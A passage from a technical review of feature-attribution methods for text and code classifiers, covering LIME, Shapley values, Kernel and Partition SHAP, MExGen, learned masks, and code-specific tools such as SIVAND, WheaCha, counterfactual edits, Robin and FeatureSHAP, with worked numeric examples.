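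Other defaults can also change the result. LIME normally deletes all occurrences of a word together, so it gives one score to the two opposing uses of "not" in "The jokes are not funny, but the film is not dull". The documentation recommends scoring each position separately only if the classifier uses word order, as transformers do. The default therefore suits older classifiers that only count words. When LIME scores positions separately, it replaces words with the made-up word "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them. The Interpreto library's version of LIME makes only 100 copies by default, removes each word with a probability of one half and explains logits rather than probabilities. Two heatmaps labelled "LIME" may therefore come from quite different calculations.

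The kernel width is the hardest setting to justify. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their texts, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. According to the documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, changing the size of the neighbourhood can produce opposite explanations. Both signs are valid, because a narrow kernel gives scores that describe how the classifier reacts to small edits, while a wide one gives scores that also reflect its reaction to texts with most of their words removed.

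### LIME on classifiers with known formulas

Mardaoui and Garreau also examined whether LIME gives sensible scores for classifiers so simple that the right answer is obvious from the formula. One was a linear model of TF-IDF values (short for term frequency–inverse document frequency). These represent a text by one number for each word in the vocabulary. The number is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the collection. If word $j$ occurs $m_j$ times in the text and appears in $N_j$ of the collection's $N$ documents, its value is

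$$\phi_j = \frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}}, \qquad v_j = \log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1$$

In a collection of 999 reviews, for example, a word found in 9 of them has a $v$ of 5.6, and a word found in 499 has a $v$ of 1.7. Dividing by the square root keeps long texts from getting larger values than short ones.

The linear model multiplies each TF-IDF value by a coefficient $\lambda_j$ and adds up the results, so word $j$ contributes exactly $\lambda_j \phi_j$. LIME's score turns out to be approximately

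$$w_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j \phi_j$$

A word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the output but gets a LIME score of about 0.82. The score is too high because deleting words shrinks the square root that TF-IDF values are divided by, which raises the values of the remaining words. A remaining word's value grows by a factor of 1.22 on average, or 1.15 over only the copies that also keep some other given word. The fit combines these averages into a factor of 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36. This factor is the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words correctly but overstates each contribution by about a third.

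The derivation assumes that the kernel is infinitely wide, so all copies count equally, and that no single word dominates the text. But the scores also closely matched the predicted values when Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with its default settings (5,000 copies and a kernel width of 0.25) on a text with 29 distinct words.

Another classifier returned 1 if a restaurant review contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words high scores and the other 32 words scores near zero. "Food" scored higher than the other two, but the scores did not show that "food" is enough alone while "about" and "everything" work only as a pair. These results show that LIME does not fail on easy cases, but they do not extend to transformers, whose reaction to one word can depend on all the others.

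### Shapley values

In SHAP, Lundberg and Lee score a word by what it adds as the text builds up from nothing. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in random order, and noting how far each addition moves the probability. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. "Not bad" has only two:

| Order in which the words arrive | Effect of "not" | Effect of "bad" |
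|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.05 |

"Bad" now counts slightly against "positive", whereas leave-one-out gave it +0.3. The general formula groups the orders by the set $S$ of words that arrive before word $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

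The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come first. The symbol $\phi$ is the usual one for Shapley values and is unrelated to TF-IDF. An exact calculation requires running the classifier on all $2^n$ versions of the text, which takes 512 runs for "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and more than $10^{120}$ for a function of 400 tokens.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full and the empty text, here 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.7 − 0.5. A word that is not in the text gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that a word's effect stays the same or rises in every combination of words, its score does not fall. Leave-one-out also has the last property, but not the first. The first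 property matters to someone who wants to divide the credit for a prediction among the words, but much less to an editor deciding which word to cut.

The sum starts from the empty text, so the replacement function affects Shapley values in a way that it does not affect leave-one-out scores. Suppose the developer masks words instead of deleting them, and the classifier gives a text of two masks 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it gave the empty text, with all other outputs unchanged. Both Shapley values then fall by 0.1, so "bad" goes from −0.05 to −0.15, while the leave-one-out scores stay the same. In a text of $n$ words, each Shapley value would fall by only $0.2/n$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also distinguishes between filling gaps with fixed reference values and averaging over what is likely to appear beside the remaining words. The two methods give the same Shapley values only if the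 features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

### Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values without running every version. Like LIME, it fits a linear formula to damaged copies, but it weights them differently. A copy that keeps $k$ of the $n$ words has the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

For $k=0$ and $k=n$ the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match the classifier exactly on the empty and the full text. For "not bad", this fixes the starting value at 0.5 and the sum of the two scores at 0.2. The single-word texts alone would give "not" −0.1 and "bad" −0.4, a sum of −0.5. The best fit with a sum of 0.2 raises both scores by 0.35, giving the Shapley values of +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". In practice, the software runs the classifier on a sample of the possible copies, and the user chooses the sample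 size.

Kernel SHAP's weights are very different from LIME's. In a nine-word sentence, it gives a copy with only one word left the same weight as a copy with only one word missing, and 35 times the weight of a copy with four words left. LIME gives the copy with one word left a weight of only 0.03. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions (2016)*, the choice of weights significantly affects how a method divides non-linear effects among the features. *Improving KernelSHAP (2020)* points out that several other weightings also produce recognisable scores. Equal weights reproduced the Shapley values of "not bad" only because the text has two words, and they generally don't reproduce them for texts of three or more words.

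For text, the SHAP library has a grouped variant called Partition SHAP. It arranges the tokens in a tree that joins neighbours into pairs, pairs into longer stretches, and finally everything into the whole text. It then calculates Owen values, a form of the Shapley value for grouped players, which here are tokens. The average covers only orders in which each group's tokens are added consecutively. If "not" and "bad" form a group in a three-word text, this excludes two of the six possible orders, those that add the third word between them.

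Grouping tokens greatly reduces the computation. With 16 tokens in a balanced tree, the full calculation needs 172 versions of the text instead of 65,536, and the number grows roughly with the square of the text's length instead of doubling with each added token. However, the scores depend on the tree, so grouping "bad" with the following word instead of with "not" can change both words' scores.

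If the method reaches its limit on runs before splitting a group, every token in that group gets the same score. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes this as its way of handling long inputs. Splitting a score of 0.2 for "not bad" equally would give each word +0.1, so "bad" would again count as positive.

| Method | "not" | "bad" | What the score describes |
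|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +0.60 | +0.30 | The effect of deleting the word from the finished text |
| Linear fit, four versions equal | +0.25 | −0.05 | The word's part in the best linear summary of all versions |
| Shapley value | +0.25 | −0.05 | The average effect of adding the word, over all orders |
| Partition SHAP, group left whole | +0.10 | +0.10 | An equal share of the phrase's effect |

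These calculations are all correct and use the same classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore says it is usually meaningless to ask which of two conflicting explanations is right, because the answer depends on which properties one wants the scores to have.

### Why two runs can differ

LIME and most estimates of Shapley values rely on random samples, so a second run on the same text can give different scores. In "not bad", for example, the effect of "bad" in a single random order is either +0.3 or −0.4, with equal probability. An average over 10 random orders typically misses the true value of −0.05 by about 0.11 and has the wrong sign in 38 percent of runs. With 1,000 orders, the typical error is 0.011 and a wrong sign is very unlikely. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many runs of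 the classifier.

A word with a large score keeps its sign and rank even with few samples. Words with scores near zero and words whose effects vary widely between contexts are the most likely to change colour between runs. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* found that, for the same number of samples, a regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than an average over random orders. The tests used two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used only 3 of its 100 features.

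Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores also converge as the number of copies grows, but their guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. The number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which alone is about $10^{69}$ at the default width $\nu$. In their experiments, 5,000 copies, far fewer than the guarantee requires, were enough for fairly stable scores on texts of around 30 distinct words.

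Users can fix the random seed in the LIME software to make a run repeatable. This helps with debugging, but each run then has the same random error. Comparing scores from several seeds gives a better idea of which colours to trust, though it doesn't detect errors shared by all runs, such as those caused by an unsuitable kernel width. With more samples, the Shapley estimate for "bad" approaches −0.05, not the +0.3 that leave-one-out gives.

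### What one score per word leaves out

The methods disagree about "not bad" because the two words interact. Added to the empty text, "not" changes the probability by −0.1 and "bad" by −0.4. If these effects simply added up, the full review would have a probability of 0.0. It has 0.7, and the difference is the interaction:

$$f(\text{not bad}) - f(\text{not}) - f(\text{bad}) + f(\text{empty}) = 0.7 - 0.4 - 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7$$

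The interaction of 0.7 is larger than any score in the table, but none of the methods reports it. Leave-one-out adds the full 0.7 to each word's separate effect, so it counts the interaction twice and its scores add up to too much. The Shapley value adds half, 0.35, to each. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only two coloured words cannot recover the interaction.

When two words are redundant, like "superb" and "wonderful", their interaction is negative. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to a text containing either word or both, and 0.5 to the empty text. Leave-one-out then scores each word zero. The Shapley values are +0.2 each, which shows that the words matter. However, the Shapley values would be the same if each word independently raised the probability by 0.2, in which case deleting one would lower the probability by 0.2.

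One remedy is to score pairs of tokens. Sun describes explanations that use a matrix with a score for every pair. In her fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" occurs in both a claim and the evidence for it. A matrix can show that the match between the two occurrences supports the verdict, while separate scores can only highlight the name. But a source-code function of 400 tokens has 79,800 pairs, too many for a reader to take in, and pair scores could still miss an effect that requires "about", "everything" and a third word together.

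*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because of the missing information, using scores to infer how a model reacts to changes in the input can be no better than random guessing. The theorems cover methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as the empty text, and the scores for the sum of two models must equal the sums of their separate scores. Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. The theorems also assume a wide range of possible models, as with neural networks, and a user who has only the scores to go on.

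A second invented classifier gives the empty text a probability of 0.5, "not" 0.8, "bad" 0.5 and "not bad" 0.7. Its Shapley values are +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", the same as the first classifier's. But deleting "bad" now raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.8, whereas with the first classifier it lowered the probability to 0.4. The Shapley values alone can't distinguish these two cases, but running the classifier once more, on the text without "bad", can. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly.

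*Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the theorems too broadly, as ruling out any method that meets a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorems don't cover leave-one-out scores, which do not add up in the required way, and generally don't cover LIME's for the same reason. That does not make either method a reliable guide to the effect of other changes in the text. The theorems are also worst-case results, which prove that misleading models exist within the range considered but leave open how often a trained classifier is one of them. They are consistent with the definition of a Shapley value as an average over orders.

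### Coarse-to-fine scoring for long texts

Thousands of runs per explanation are practical for a small classifier, but not for a language model with billions of parameters and a long input document. MExGen, developed by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, reduces the number of runs by starting with large units. It splits the text into paragraphs or sentences, scores each one, and divides only the highest-scoring units into phrases or words. It then scores the new mixture of large and small units. Each undivided unit keeps a single score.

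For the 19-sentence film reviews from the previous section, splitting the three highest-scoring sentences after the first pass gives about 77 units. The two passes together take about 97 runs, compared with 389 for leave-one-out over single tokens.

Within each pass, MExGen can use leave-one-out or versions of LIME and SHAP that need less computation. Its version of LIME makes 5 or 10 copies per unit instead of 5,000 in total, and removes only a few units at a time, so the copies stay close to the original. Its version of SHAP builds on *L-Shapley and C-Shapley (2018)* and considers only combinations of units near the one it is scoring. For models that return text instead of a class, MExGen turns the output into a number, such as the probability of the original answer or the similarity between the new answer and the original.

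Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the system on summaries and on questions about a paragraph. They removed the highest-scoring units, up to 20 percent of the tokens, and measured how far the output moved from the original. Higher figures are better but can be compared only within a row.

| Task and model | MExGen's LIME | MExGen's SHAP | MExGen's leave-one-out | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
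| News summaries (XSUM), DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Questions (SQuAD), Llama-3 8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

Partition SHAP had at least as many runs as MExGen but won in only one of the eight combinations of task and model, the one with Flan-UL2. Part of MExGen's lead probably comes from its units, which follow the grammar of the sentence. In the one case where ordinary LIME could use the same units and number of runs, it did clearly worse than MExGen's version, which suggests that staying close to the original text also helps. Leave-one-out was only slightly behind the more elaborate methods in most combinations. The test deletes units from the full text, so it favours methods that measure the effect of small deletions.

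The researchers also asked two language models to rank the parts of the input by importance to the summary. For DeepSeek-V3, the larger of the two, MExGen's LIME scored 12.7 on one set of articles, compared with 10.5 for the model's own ranking. On the other set, the scores were 14.1 and 13.5. Asking a model to explain itself takes only one query, but in these tests it was less accurate than measuring the model's reactions.

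Coarse-to-fine scoring can miss important words. The unit "not bad" scores only +0.2, so the search might never divide it, even though the interaction between its two words is 0.7. Two sentences that make the same point can both score near zero, for the same reason that "superb" and "wonderful" did. By default, MExGen also divides only units with high scores and leaves strongly negative ones whole, so someone who wants to know which words counted against a classifier's decision would need to change that rule. The tests of MExGen did not include any classifiers.

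### Learned masks

A network can also learn to produce the scores. Most of the computation then happens during training, and each later explanation takes little. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the explainer, to give each token a value between 0 and 1 for each class, and leaves the classifier unchanged. The value multiplies the token's embedding, so 0.25 shrinks the embedding to a quarter of its length without changing its direction.

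Training has four aims. The classifier should still give the right class for the masked text, and it should be as uncertain as possible when given only what the mask hid. The mask should cover neither too much nor too little, and neighbouring tokens should have similar mask values.

Berman and colleagues tried this on a classifier that assigns DNA sequences, each about 250 tokens long, to one of 4 superkingdoms, 55 phyla and 1,878 genera. The percentages are balanced accuracies, which weight every class equally.

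| What the classifier reads | Superkingdom (%) | Phylum (%) | Genus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05 | 97.39 | 71.67 |
| Masked sequence | 98.39 | 95.51 | 69.88 |
| Opposite mask | 46.70 | 28.21 | 5.71 |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42 | 52.6 | 40.86 |

The difference between the masked sequence and the opposite mask shows that the explainer found tokens that matter. But the masks hid less than the second row suggests. The average mask value was 0.73, and about two thirds were above 0.5. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 cut the accuracy for superkingdoms by 22 percentage points, so tokens with low values must still have carried useful information. A heatmap that left those tokens uncoloured would be misleading.

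The researchers also cut the sequences into the stretches that the rounded mask kept and those it hid, and had the classifier read each stretch separately. The classifier reached 69.98 percent for superkingdoms on the kept stretches and 47.13 percent on the hidden ones, so it was probably not reacting mainly to the pattern of gaps.

Training the explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes on one graphics processor. The trained explainer then produced masks for 103,638 test sequences in 20 minutes. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each taxonomic rank. At that rate, explaining all the test sequences at all three ranks would take about three months without parallel processing. LIME would be much faster for a single explanation, since it needs no training.

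Berman and colleagues consider their masks easier to read than LIME's scattered tokens, on the basis of one pictured example. The masks form continuous blocks partly because training penalises differences between neighbouring values, so they are no evidence that the classifier relies on continuous blocks of text. If it relies on scattered tokens, LIME's explanation could be more faithful. The mask values also have no sign, so a mask for "positive" could not mark a word as evidence against that class. Training the explainer requires access to the classifier's embeddings and gradients. Berman and colleagues expect the method to carry over easily to ordinary text, but they leave testing this to future work.

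## What changes when the input is a program

Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values are calculated the same way for code as for prose, but removing a token usually does more damage to a program. A reader can guess the meaning of "The plot is but the acting is superb", whereas a compiler rejects a program with one bracket missing. If a classifier was trained on working code, its training data contained few programs like that. Programs also repeat names far more often than prose does, and much of their meaning is in symbols and spacing that tools for text ignore.

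### A function with a word missing

This invented Python function takes money out of an account unless the balance is too low:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount > balance:
        return balance
    balance = balance - amount
    return balance
```

A Python parser splits the program into 22 tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation. Deleting a single token leaves valid Python for only six of them, even after cleaning up leftover spaces. For example, deleting the second `balance` in the fourth line leaves `balance = - amount`, which is valid but negates `amount` instead of subtracting it from `balance`.

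LIME's standard software for text handles this function badly. By default, it treats every unbroken run of letters, digits and underscores as a word, and everything in between as a separator that it never removes. It therefore finds only six distinct words: `def`, `withdraw`, `balance`, `amount`, `if` and `return`. The operators, brackets, colons and indentation get no score. If a programmer typed `<` instead of `>`, and a bug detector flagged the function because of it, LIME could not colour the `<`.

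Since LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, deleting `balance` leaves six gaps:

```python
def withdraw(, amount):
    if amount > :
        return 
     =  - amount
    return 
```

None of the six versions with one word missing is valid Python. Even deleting `return` causes an indentation error, because the space after it remains and shifts the last line one column to the right. A developer can give LIME a different splitting rule, such as a code tokenizer, so that brackets and operators also get scores. By default, though, LIME removes all copies of a token together, so it deletes every opening bracket at once.

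Most models of code do not require input that compiles, as Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) note in *WheaCha*, and a model that reads code as a plain sequence of tokens returns a probability for any input. As with ungrammatical sentences, though, that probability may reflect the broken syntax rather than the missing token. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* gives the example of replacing a function's return value with `await 5`, which makes no sense. If a classifier then stops predicting a slowdown, the return value was not necessarily the reason for its original prediction.

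### Which part of a program to score

A classifier may read a program in different pieces from those a programmer sees. *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares eight models of code, two that read plain text and six that use the syntax tree. A syntax tree represents a program as nested parts, such as the expression `balance - amount` inside an assignment inside a function. One of the models, code2vec, reads paths through the tree from one name or symbol to another, so deleting a name removes every path that ends there. Another, ASTNN, reads a sequence of small trees, one per statement.

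For the models that read text, Han and colleagues split names at their capital letters, so `fastPathOrderedEmit` became four subwords. This keeps the vocabulary small. In a test on finding duplicate code, a model that splits names needed 20,659 entries, compared with 43,343 for a similar model that keeps them whole. Splitting also lets an explanation method remove part of a name. Deleting `Ordered` from one occurrence leaves `fastPathEmit`, which is valid syntax but a name the program never defines.

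The table shows the main choices for the `withdraw` function.

| Unit | Number in `withdraw` | What is left after removing one |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 22 | Valid Python in 6 cases |
| Identifier, everywhere it occurs | 3 | Never valid Python, though renaming it everywhere works |
| Line | 5 | Valid Python only for the last two lines |
| Statement directly inside the function | 3 | Always valid Python |
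| Syntax-tree node | Anything from one name to the whole function | Depends on the node |

Lines are convenient to display, but they are not syntactic units, so deleting one can make the code invalid. Deleting the second line of `withdraw` leaves an over-indented `return`, and deleting the third leaves an empty `if`. Deleting both removes a complete statement and causes no error, but the function then lets customers withdraw more than they have. If a detector now reports a flaw, it is correct, and the change in its output measures its response to a different program with a different correct answer.

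Many tools score tokens and then combine the scores into one number per line or statement, and the rule for combining them can change which line looks most important. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if a function contains `request`, `execute` and `+`, and 0 otherwise. `request` is on line A, the other two are on line B, and each line has ten tokens.

| How the line gets its score | Line A | Line B |
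|---|---|---|
| Add up the tokens' leave-one-out scores | 1 | 2 |
| Average them | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Take the highest | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the whole line and run the detector again | 1 | 1 |
| Add up the tokens' Shapley values | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Calculate Shapley values with lines as the units | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The detector depends equally on both lines, but three of the six rules rank line B above line A. Summing token scores favours lines with many relevant tokens, while averaging lowers the scores of long lines with many neutral ones. The last two rows show that grouping tokens before scoring them is a different calculation from scoring them individually and summing the results.

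### Shrinking a program while the prediction holds

One way to avoid combining scores is not to calculate any. Rabin and colleagues' tool, SIVAND, looks for a small remnant of the program that still produces the original prediction. It uses delta debugging, a technique that programmers developed to shrink an input that makes software fail. In outline, delta debugging works like this:

1. Cut the program into pieces.
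2. Run the model on each piece alone, and on the program without each piece.
3. If the prediction survives in one of these versions, continue with that version.
4. If it survives in none, cut the program into smaller pieces and try again. Stop when no single piece can go without changing the prediction.

This resembles the input reduction that shortened a question to "did", and it has the same weakness. What remains is enough to produce the prediction, but it may have played no part in the original one. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a Java method whose name a model must predict. The method fetches a list called `mItems` and stops early if the requested position is greater than the list's size. Otherwise it creates an item, inserts it at that position, notifies the rest of the program and writes a log message.

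The seq-GNN model correctly predicted the method name `addItem` with a probability of 0.743. It predicted the same name when given only the line `log("Add item;");`, so a search like SIVAND's, which shrinks the input while keeping the prediction the same, could stop at that line. But deleting the line from the full method hardly changed the probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' tests, deleting the code SIVAND had found almost never changed a prediction.

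They therefore add a second condition. They call the part of a program that explains a prediction the "wheat" and everything else the "chaff". If $M$ is the model, $P$ the program and $W$ the wheat, then

$$M(W) = M(P) \quad\text{and}\quad M(P \setminus W) \neq M(P)$$

The wheat is the shortest part of a program that produces the original prediction on its own and whose removal changes that prediction. The definition requires the shortest part because the whole program always meets both conditions.

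The tool searches in two stages. It first tries every statement alone, then every pair, then every set of three, until it finds a set that meets both conditions. In the example, it finds `mItems.add(position, genItem());`. It then tries to delete each name in that statement. If a name cannot be deleted, the tool tries replacing it with a word the model has never seen. If the prediction stays the same, it depends on having something in that position but not on that particular name. The final result in the example is `mItems.add()`.

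Delta debugging with the same two conditions could not reduce this method further than `size(); return; mItems.add(position);`. Deleting `size`, `return` or `position` on its own changed the prediction, although deleting all three together did not. Delta debugging works reliably only if adding irrelevant code never changes the outcome, which is not guaranteed with a neural network.

The researchers tested the tool on four models. Code2vec and seq-GNN predict method names, a third model finds wrongly used variables, and CodeBERT writes documentation for Java methods, so its results concern summarization rather than classification. The wheat averaged 5.7 to 9.9 tokens, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 10.0 to 17.1 for delta debugging. A search took under 20 seconds on average. For 79,208 programs that were small enough, or had small enough wheat, the team also spent almost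 three months checking every shorter sequence of tokens and found no smaller wheat.

The content of the wheat matters more than its size. In 49 to 78 percent of programs, it consisted only of names, with no expressions or other structure. For a method that sorts an array, the wheat was the variable name `swapped`. A person would recognise the algorithm from its nested comparisons and exchanges, but the model relied on a name that programmers often use in sorting code.

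Wang and colleagues also tried to rule out unfamiliar inputs as the cause of their results. They generated code fragments like those their search produces, had 458 students and 84 professional developers check the labels, and retrained the models with the fragments included. After retraining, the wheat was unchanged for 92 to 97 percent of test programs, compared with 38 to 46 percent for SIVAND's explanations. This is good evidence that the wheat is stable, but the comparison with SIVAND is less convincing, because the extra training data came from Wang and colleagues' own search procedure. Many different remnants may also be enough to produce a prediction, so a small change in the model can lead SIVAND to a different one, which wouldn't prove the original wrong.

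The same paper reports how often attribution methods find the wheat, the smallest set of tokens that decides a prediction. The tokens with the highest 50 percent of SHAP scores contained all of the wheat in only 6 to 16 percent of programs. Integrated Gradients did about as badly, at 9 to 14 percent, while attention weights reached 51 to 63 percent. This comparison treats the wheat as the correct explanation, but the wheat and the scores measure different things. The wheat is a set of tokens with no scores, negative evidence or degrees of importance. Shapley values average over all combinations of tokens, and they need not be highest for the tokens in the wheat.

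The tool can search the training data for programs with similar wheat, to show where the model may have learned a pattern. Thirty-two data scientists rated the accuracy of these explanations at 4.5 out of 5, but rated their comfort with using the model with these explanations at only 3.1. Some said that knowing the reason did not help much when it was an almost random piece of text. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the technique finds the programs the model learned from, which may have raised the accuracy ratings.

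### Edits that change the prediction

Someone who gets a warning about their code usually wants to know what to change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* describes a system at Facebook that shows them a small edit that would have changed the classifier's decision. The system works on diffs, the sets of added and deleted lines that programmers submit for review. Three BERT-like classifiers predict whether a diff will slow the software down, whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and whether it lets untrusted data spread through the program.

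In the paper's main example, a programmer replaces a call to `genStoreHandle` with one to `genHandle`, and the classifier predicts a slowdown. According to the explanation, the classifier would not have predicted a slowdown if the new call had been to `genSimple`. The programmer now knows that this call is the likely cause and can check it before the rest of the diff.

The search starts by masking a single token. A language model suggests replacements that fit the surrounding code, and the classifier runs on each result. If no replacement changes the decision, the search keeps the most promising token, adds a second one and tries again. Input marginalization also fills gaps with a language model, but it averages over the replacements to get a score, whereas this search treats each replacement that changes the decision as an explanation.

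The rules for a good edit came from a preliminary study with three software engineers, who discussed about ten predictions each. They found it confusing when an edit renamed a class in one place but not in others, so the system changes every occurrence of an identifier together. They also disliked edits scattered across a long diff, so the system gives priority to changes that are close together. Changing every occurrence of a common name can turn a small edit into a long list of replacements, and a later participant found one such explanation not very useful.

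The paper requires an edit to change the correct answer as well as the classifier's answer. An edit that changes only the classifier's answer is an adversarial example. The system can't check this requirement because it has no access to the correct answer, so it relies on the classifier being accurate for natural-looking code. This reliance is also useful for spotting wrong predictions. If the classifier predicts a slowdown and the only edit that changes its decision affects a button on the screen, the prediction was probably wrong.

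Three engineers and researchers then looked at explanations for 30 predictions. They found 25 of the explanations useful and correctly judged whether 26 of the predictions were right or wrong. An unreasonable explanation was the strongest clue that a prediction was wrong. Nobody judged the same predictions without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. One participant warned of confirmation bias, because a sensible-looking edit makes it easy to believe a prediction that the reader already expected to be right.

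A separate comparison used the classifier for untrusted data, for which experts had written down their own reasons. The system's explanations matched the experts' reasons in 10 of 11 cases. Compared with a method that only deletes tokens, the system won or tied in 10 cases, and the deletion method won or tied in 2. The sample is tiny, and it favours the system because the researchers started with 30 diffs and dropped every one for which their own search could not find an edit of five tokens or fewer. The method therefore found no short explanation for most diffs. When it does find one, the search takes from 30 seconds for a small diff to 10 minutes for a very large one.

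The team had first tried Integrated Gradients but gave it up because they could not get useful explanations from it. They suspect the cause is the method's path from a blank input to the real one, since nothing meaningful lies halfway between a padding symbol and a keyword such as `return`. This argument also applies to English words. They report no figures for the failed attempt.

### Keeping explanations stable when names change

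Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does, so renaming can be used to test explanations in a way that is rarely possible with prose. In *Robin*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) renamed the variables in a C program that compares two strings. The classifier put both versions in the same category, but when an explanation method picked out the five most important features of each, the two lists had only one feature in common.

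They trained a neural network, called Robin, to give more stable explanations. The training data include rewritten copies of each program, which do the same thing in a different style and get the same prediction from the classifier. The network $E$ selects the features that matter, and two other networks check its choice. One predicts the label from the selected features, with an error of $L_s$, and the other predicts it from the rest, with an error of $L_u$. Training looks for the selection that minimises

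$$L_s - L_u + L_{\text{diff}}$$

The label should be easy to predict from a good selection of features and hard to predict from the rest. $L_{\text{diff}}$ penalises differences between the features selected for a program and those selected for its rewritten copies. It is one minus the average overlap, where the overlap between two lists is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two lists of five with one feature in common have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. In a final step, training continues on artificial examples, each made by blending the numerical representations of two programs and blending their labels in the same proportion.

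The experiments used two classifiers that predate large language models. One identifies which of 204 programmers wrote a C++ file, and the other identifies which of 104 problems a C program solves. Each method selected ten features. The table compares Robin with random selection, LIME and an earlier perturbation method by Zou and colleagues. The first figure in each cell is for authorship, and the second is for the problem solved.

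| Method | Overlap after rewriting | Original classifier gives the same answer from the selected features (%) | Retrained classifier gives the same answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 / 0.03 | 2.0 / 10.3 | 2.5 / 9.2 |
| LIME | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.5 / 8.0 | 3.4 / 10.7 |
| Zou and colleagues | 0.37 / 0.39 | 33.3 / 18.8 | 69.6 / 31.6 |
| Robin | 0.93 / 0.53 | 13.7 / 20.7 | 92.7 / 83.7 |

Robin is clearly the most stable, and most of the gain remained without the penalty and the blending designed to produce it, with overlaps of 0.91 and 0.49. This is probably because a single network that explains every program produces similar explanations for similar programs anyway, whereas LIME draws new random samples each time. Robin's advantage also depended on the classifier. When Li and colleagues replaced the recurrent layers of the authorship classifier with a simpler kind of network, Robin's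 overlap fell to 0.33, barely above the 0.31 for Zou and colleagues' method.

The last column is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. Robin reads the whole program before selecting features, and training rewards any selection from which another network can predict the label. Robin could therefore learn to signal the label through its choice of features, even if the original classifier did not rely on them. Given only those features, the original authorship classifier repeated its earlier prediction in just 14 percent of cases. This figure has problems too, because a program cut down to ten features is unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

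Keeping explanations stable when variables are renamed may be the wrong goal for some classifiers. If a model recognises sorting code by the name `swapped`, renaming that variable forces it to rely on something else, even when its answer stays the same. A faithful explanation should then change. Penalising that change during training makes the explanation more consistent by hiding a real difference in how the classifier reached its decision.

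Once trained, Robin takes 2 milliseconds to explain an authorship prediction and 0.4 seconds to explain a problem-type prediction, compared with 1 to 2 minutes for LIME. Li and colleagues did not test it on CodeBERT or CodeT5, two widely used transformers for code, or on classifiers that represent programs as graphs.

### Scoring statements instead of tokens

A stable heatmap of a long function can still be hard to read. In the standard test set for classifying C programs by the problem they solve, the average program has 569 tokens, and colouring each one produces a patchwork. Vitale and colleagues argue that developers do not reason one token at a time. In their example, a prompt asks a language model for code, and the token-level map spreads the importance over dozens of word fragments. When they group the tokens into the task description and each requirement, the map has only a few blocks,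 and one requirement gets almost no colour. The developer can infer that the model either ignored this requirement or would have met it without being told, and can check the generated code to find out which.

Their method, FeatureSHAP, calculates the scores for whole groups, which they call features, in four steps:

1. A splitter divides the input into features that together contain every character of it. For source code, a parser finds the function's declaration and its top-level statements. For a prompt in English, a language model does the splitting.
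2. A modifier deletes different sets of features.
3. A comparator measures how similar the model's new output is to the original one, from 0 to 1.
4. A Shapley calculation turns the similarities into one score per feature, and the scores add up to 1.

The `withdraw` function would have four features: the declaration, the `if` statement, the subtraction and the final `return`. An exact calculation needs 16 versions of the function, whereas treating its 22 tokens separately would require more than four million. Like FeatureSHAP, earlier tools such as ASTrust explain predictions in terms of program structure. ASTrust attaches a model's confidence to parts of the syntax tree. These earlier tools need access to the model's internal values or token probabilities, while FeatureSHAP needs only inputs and outputs.

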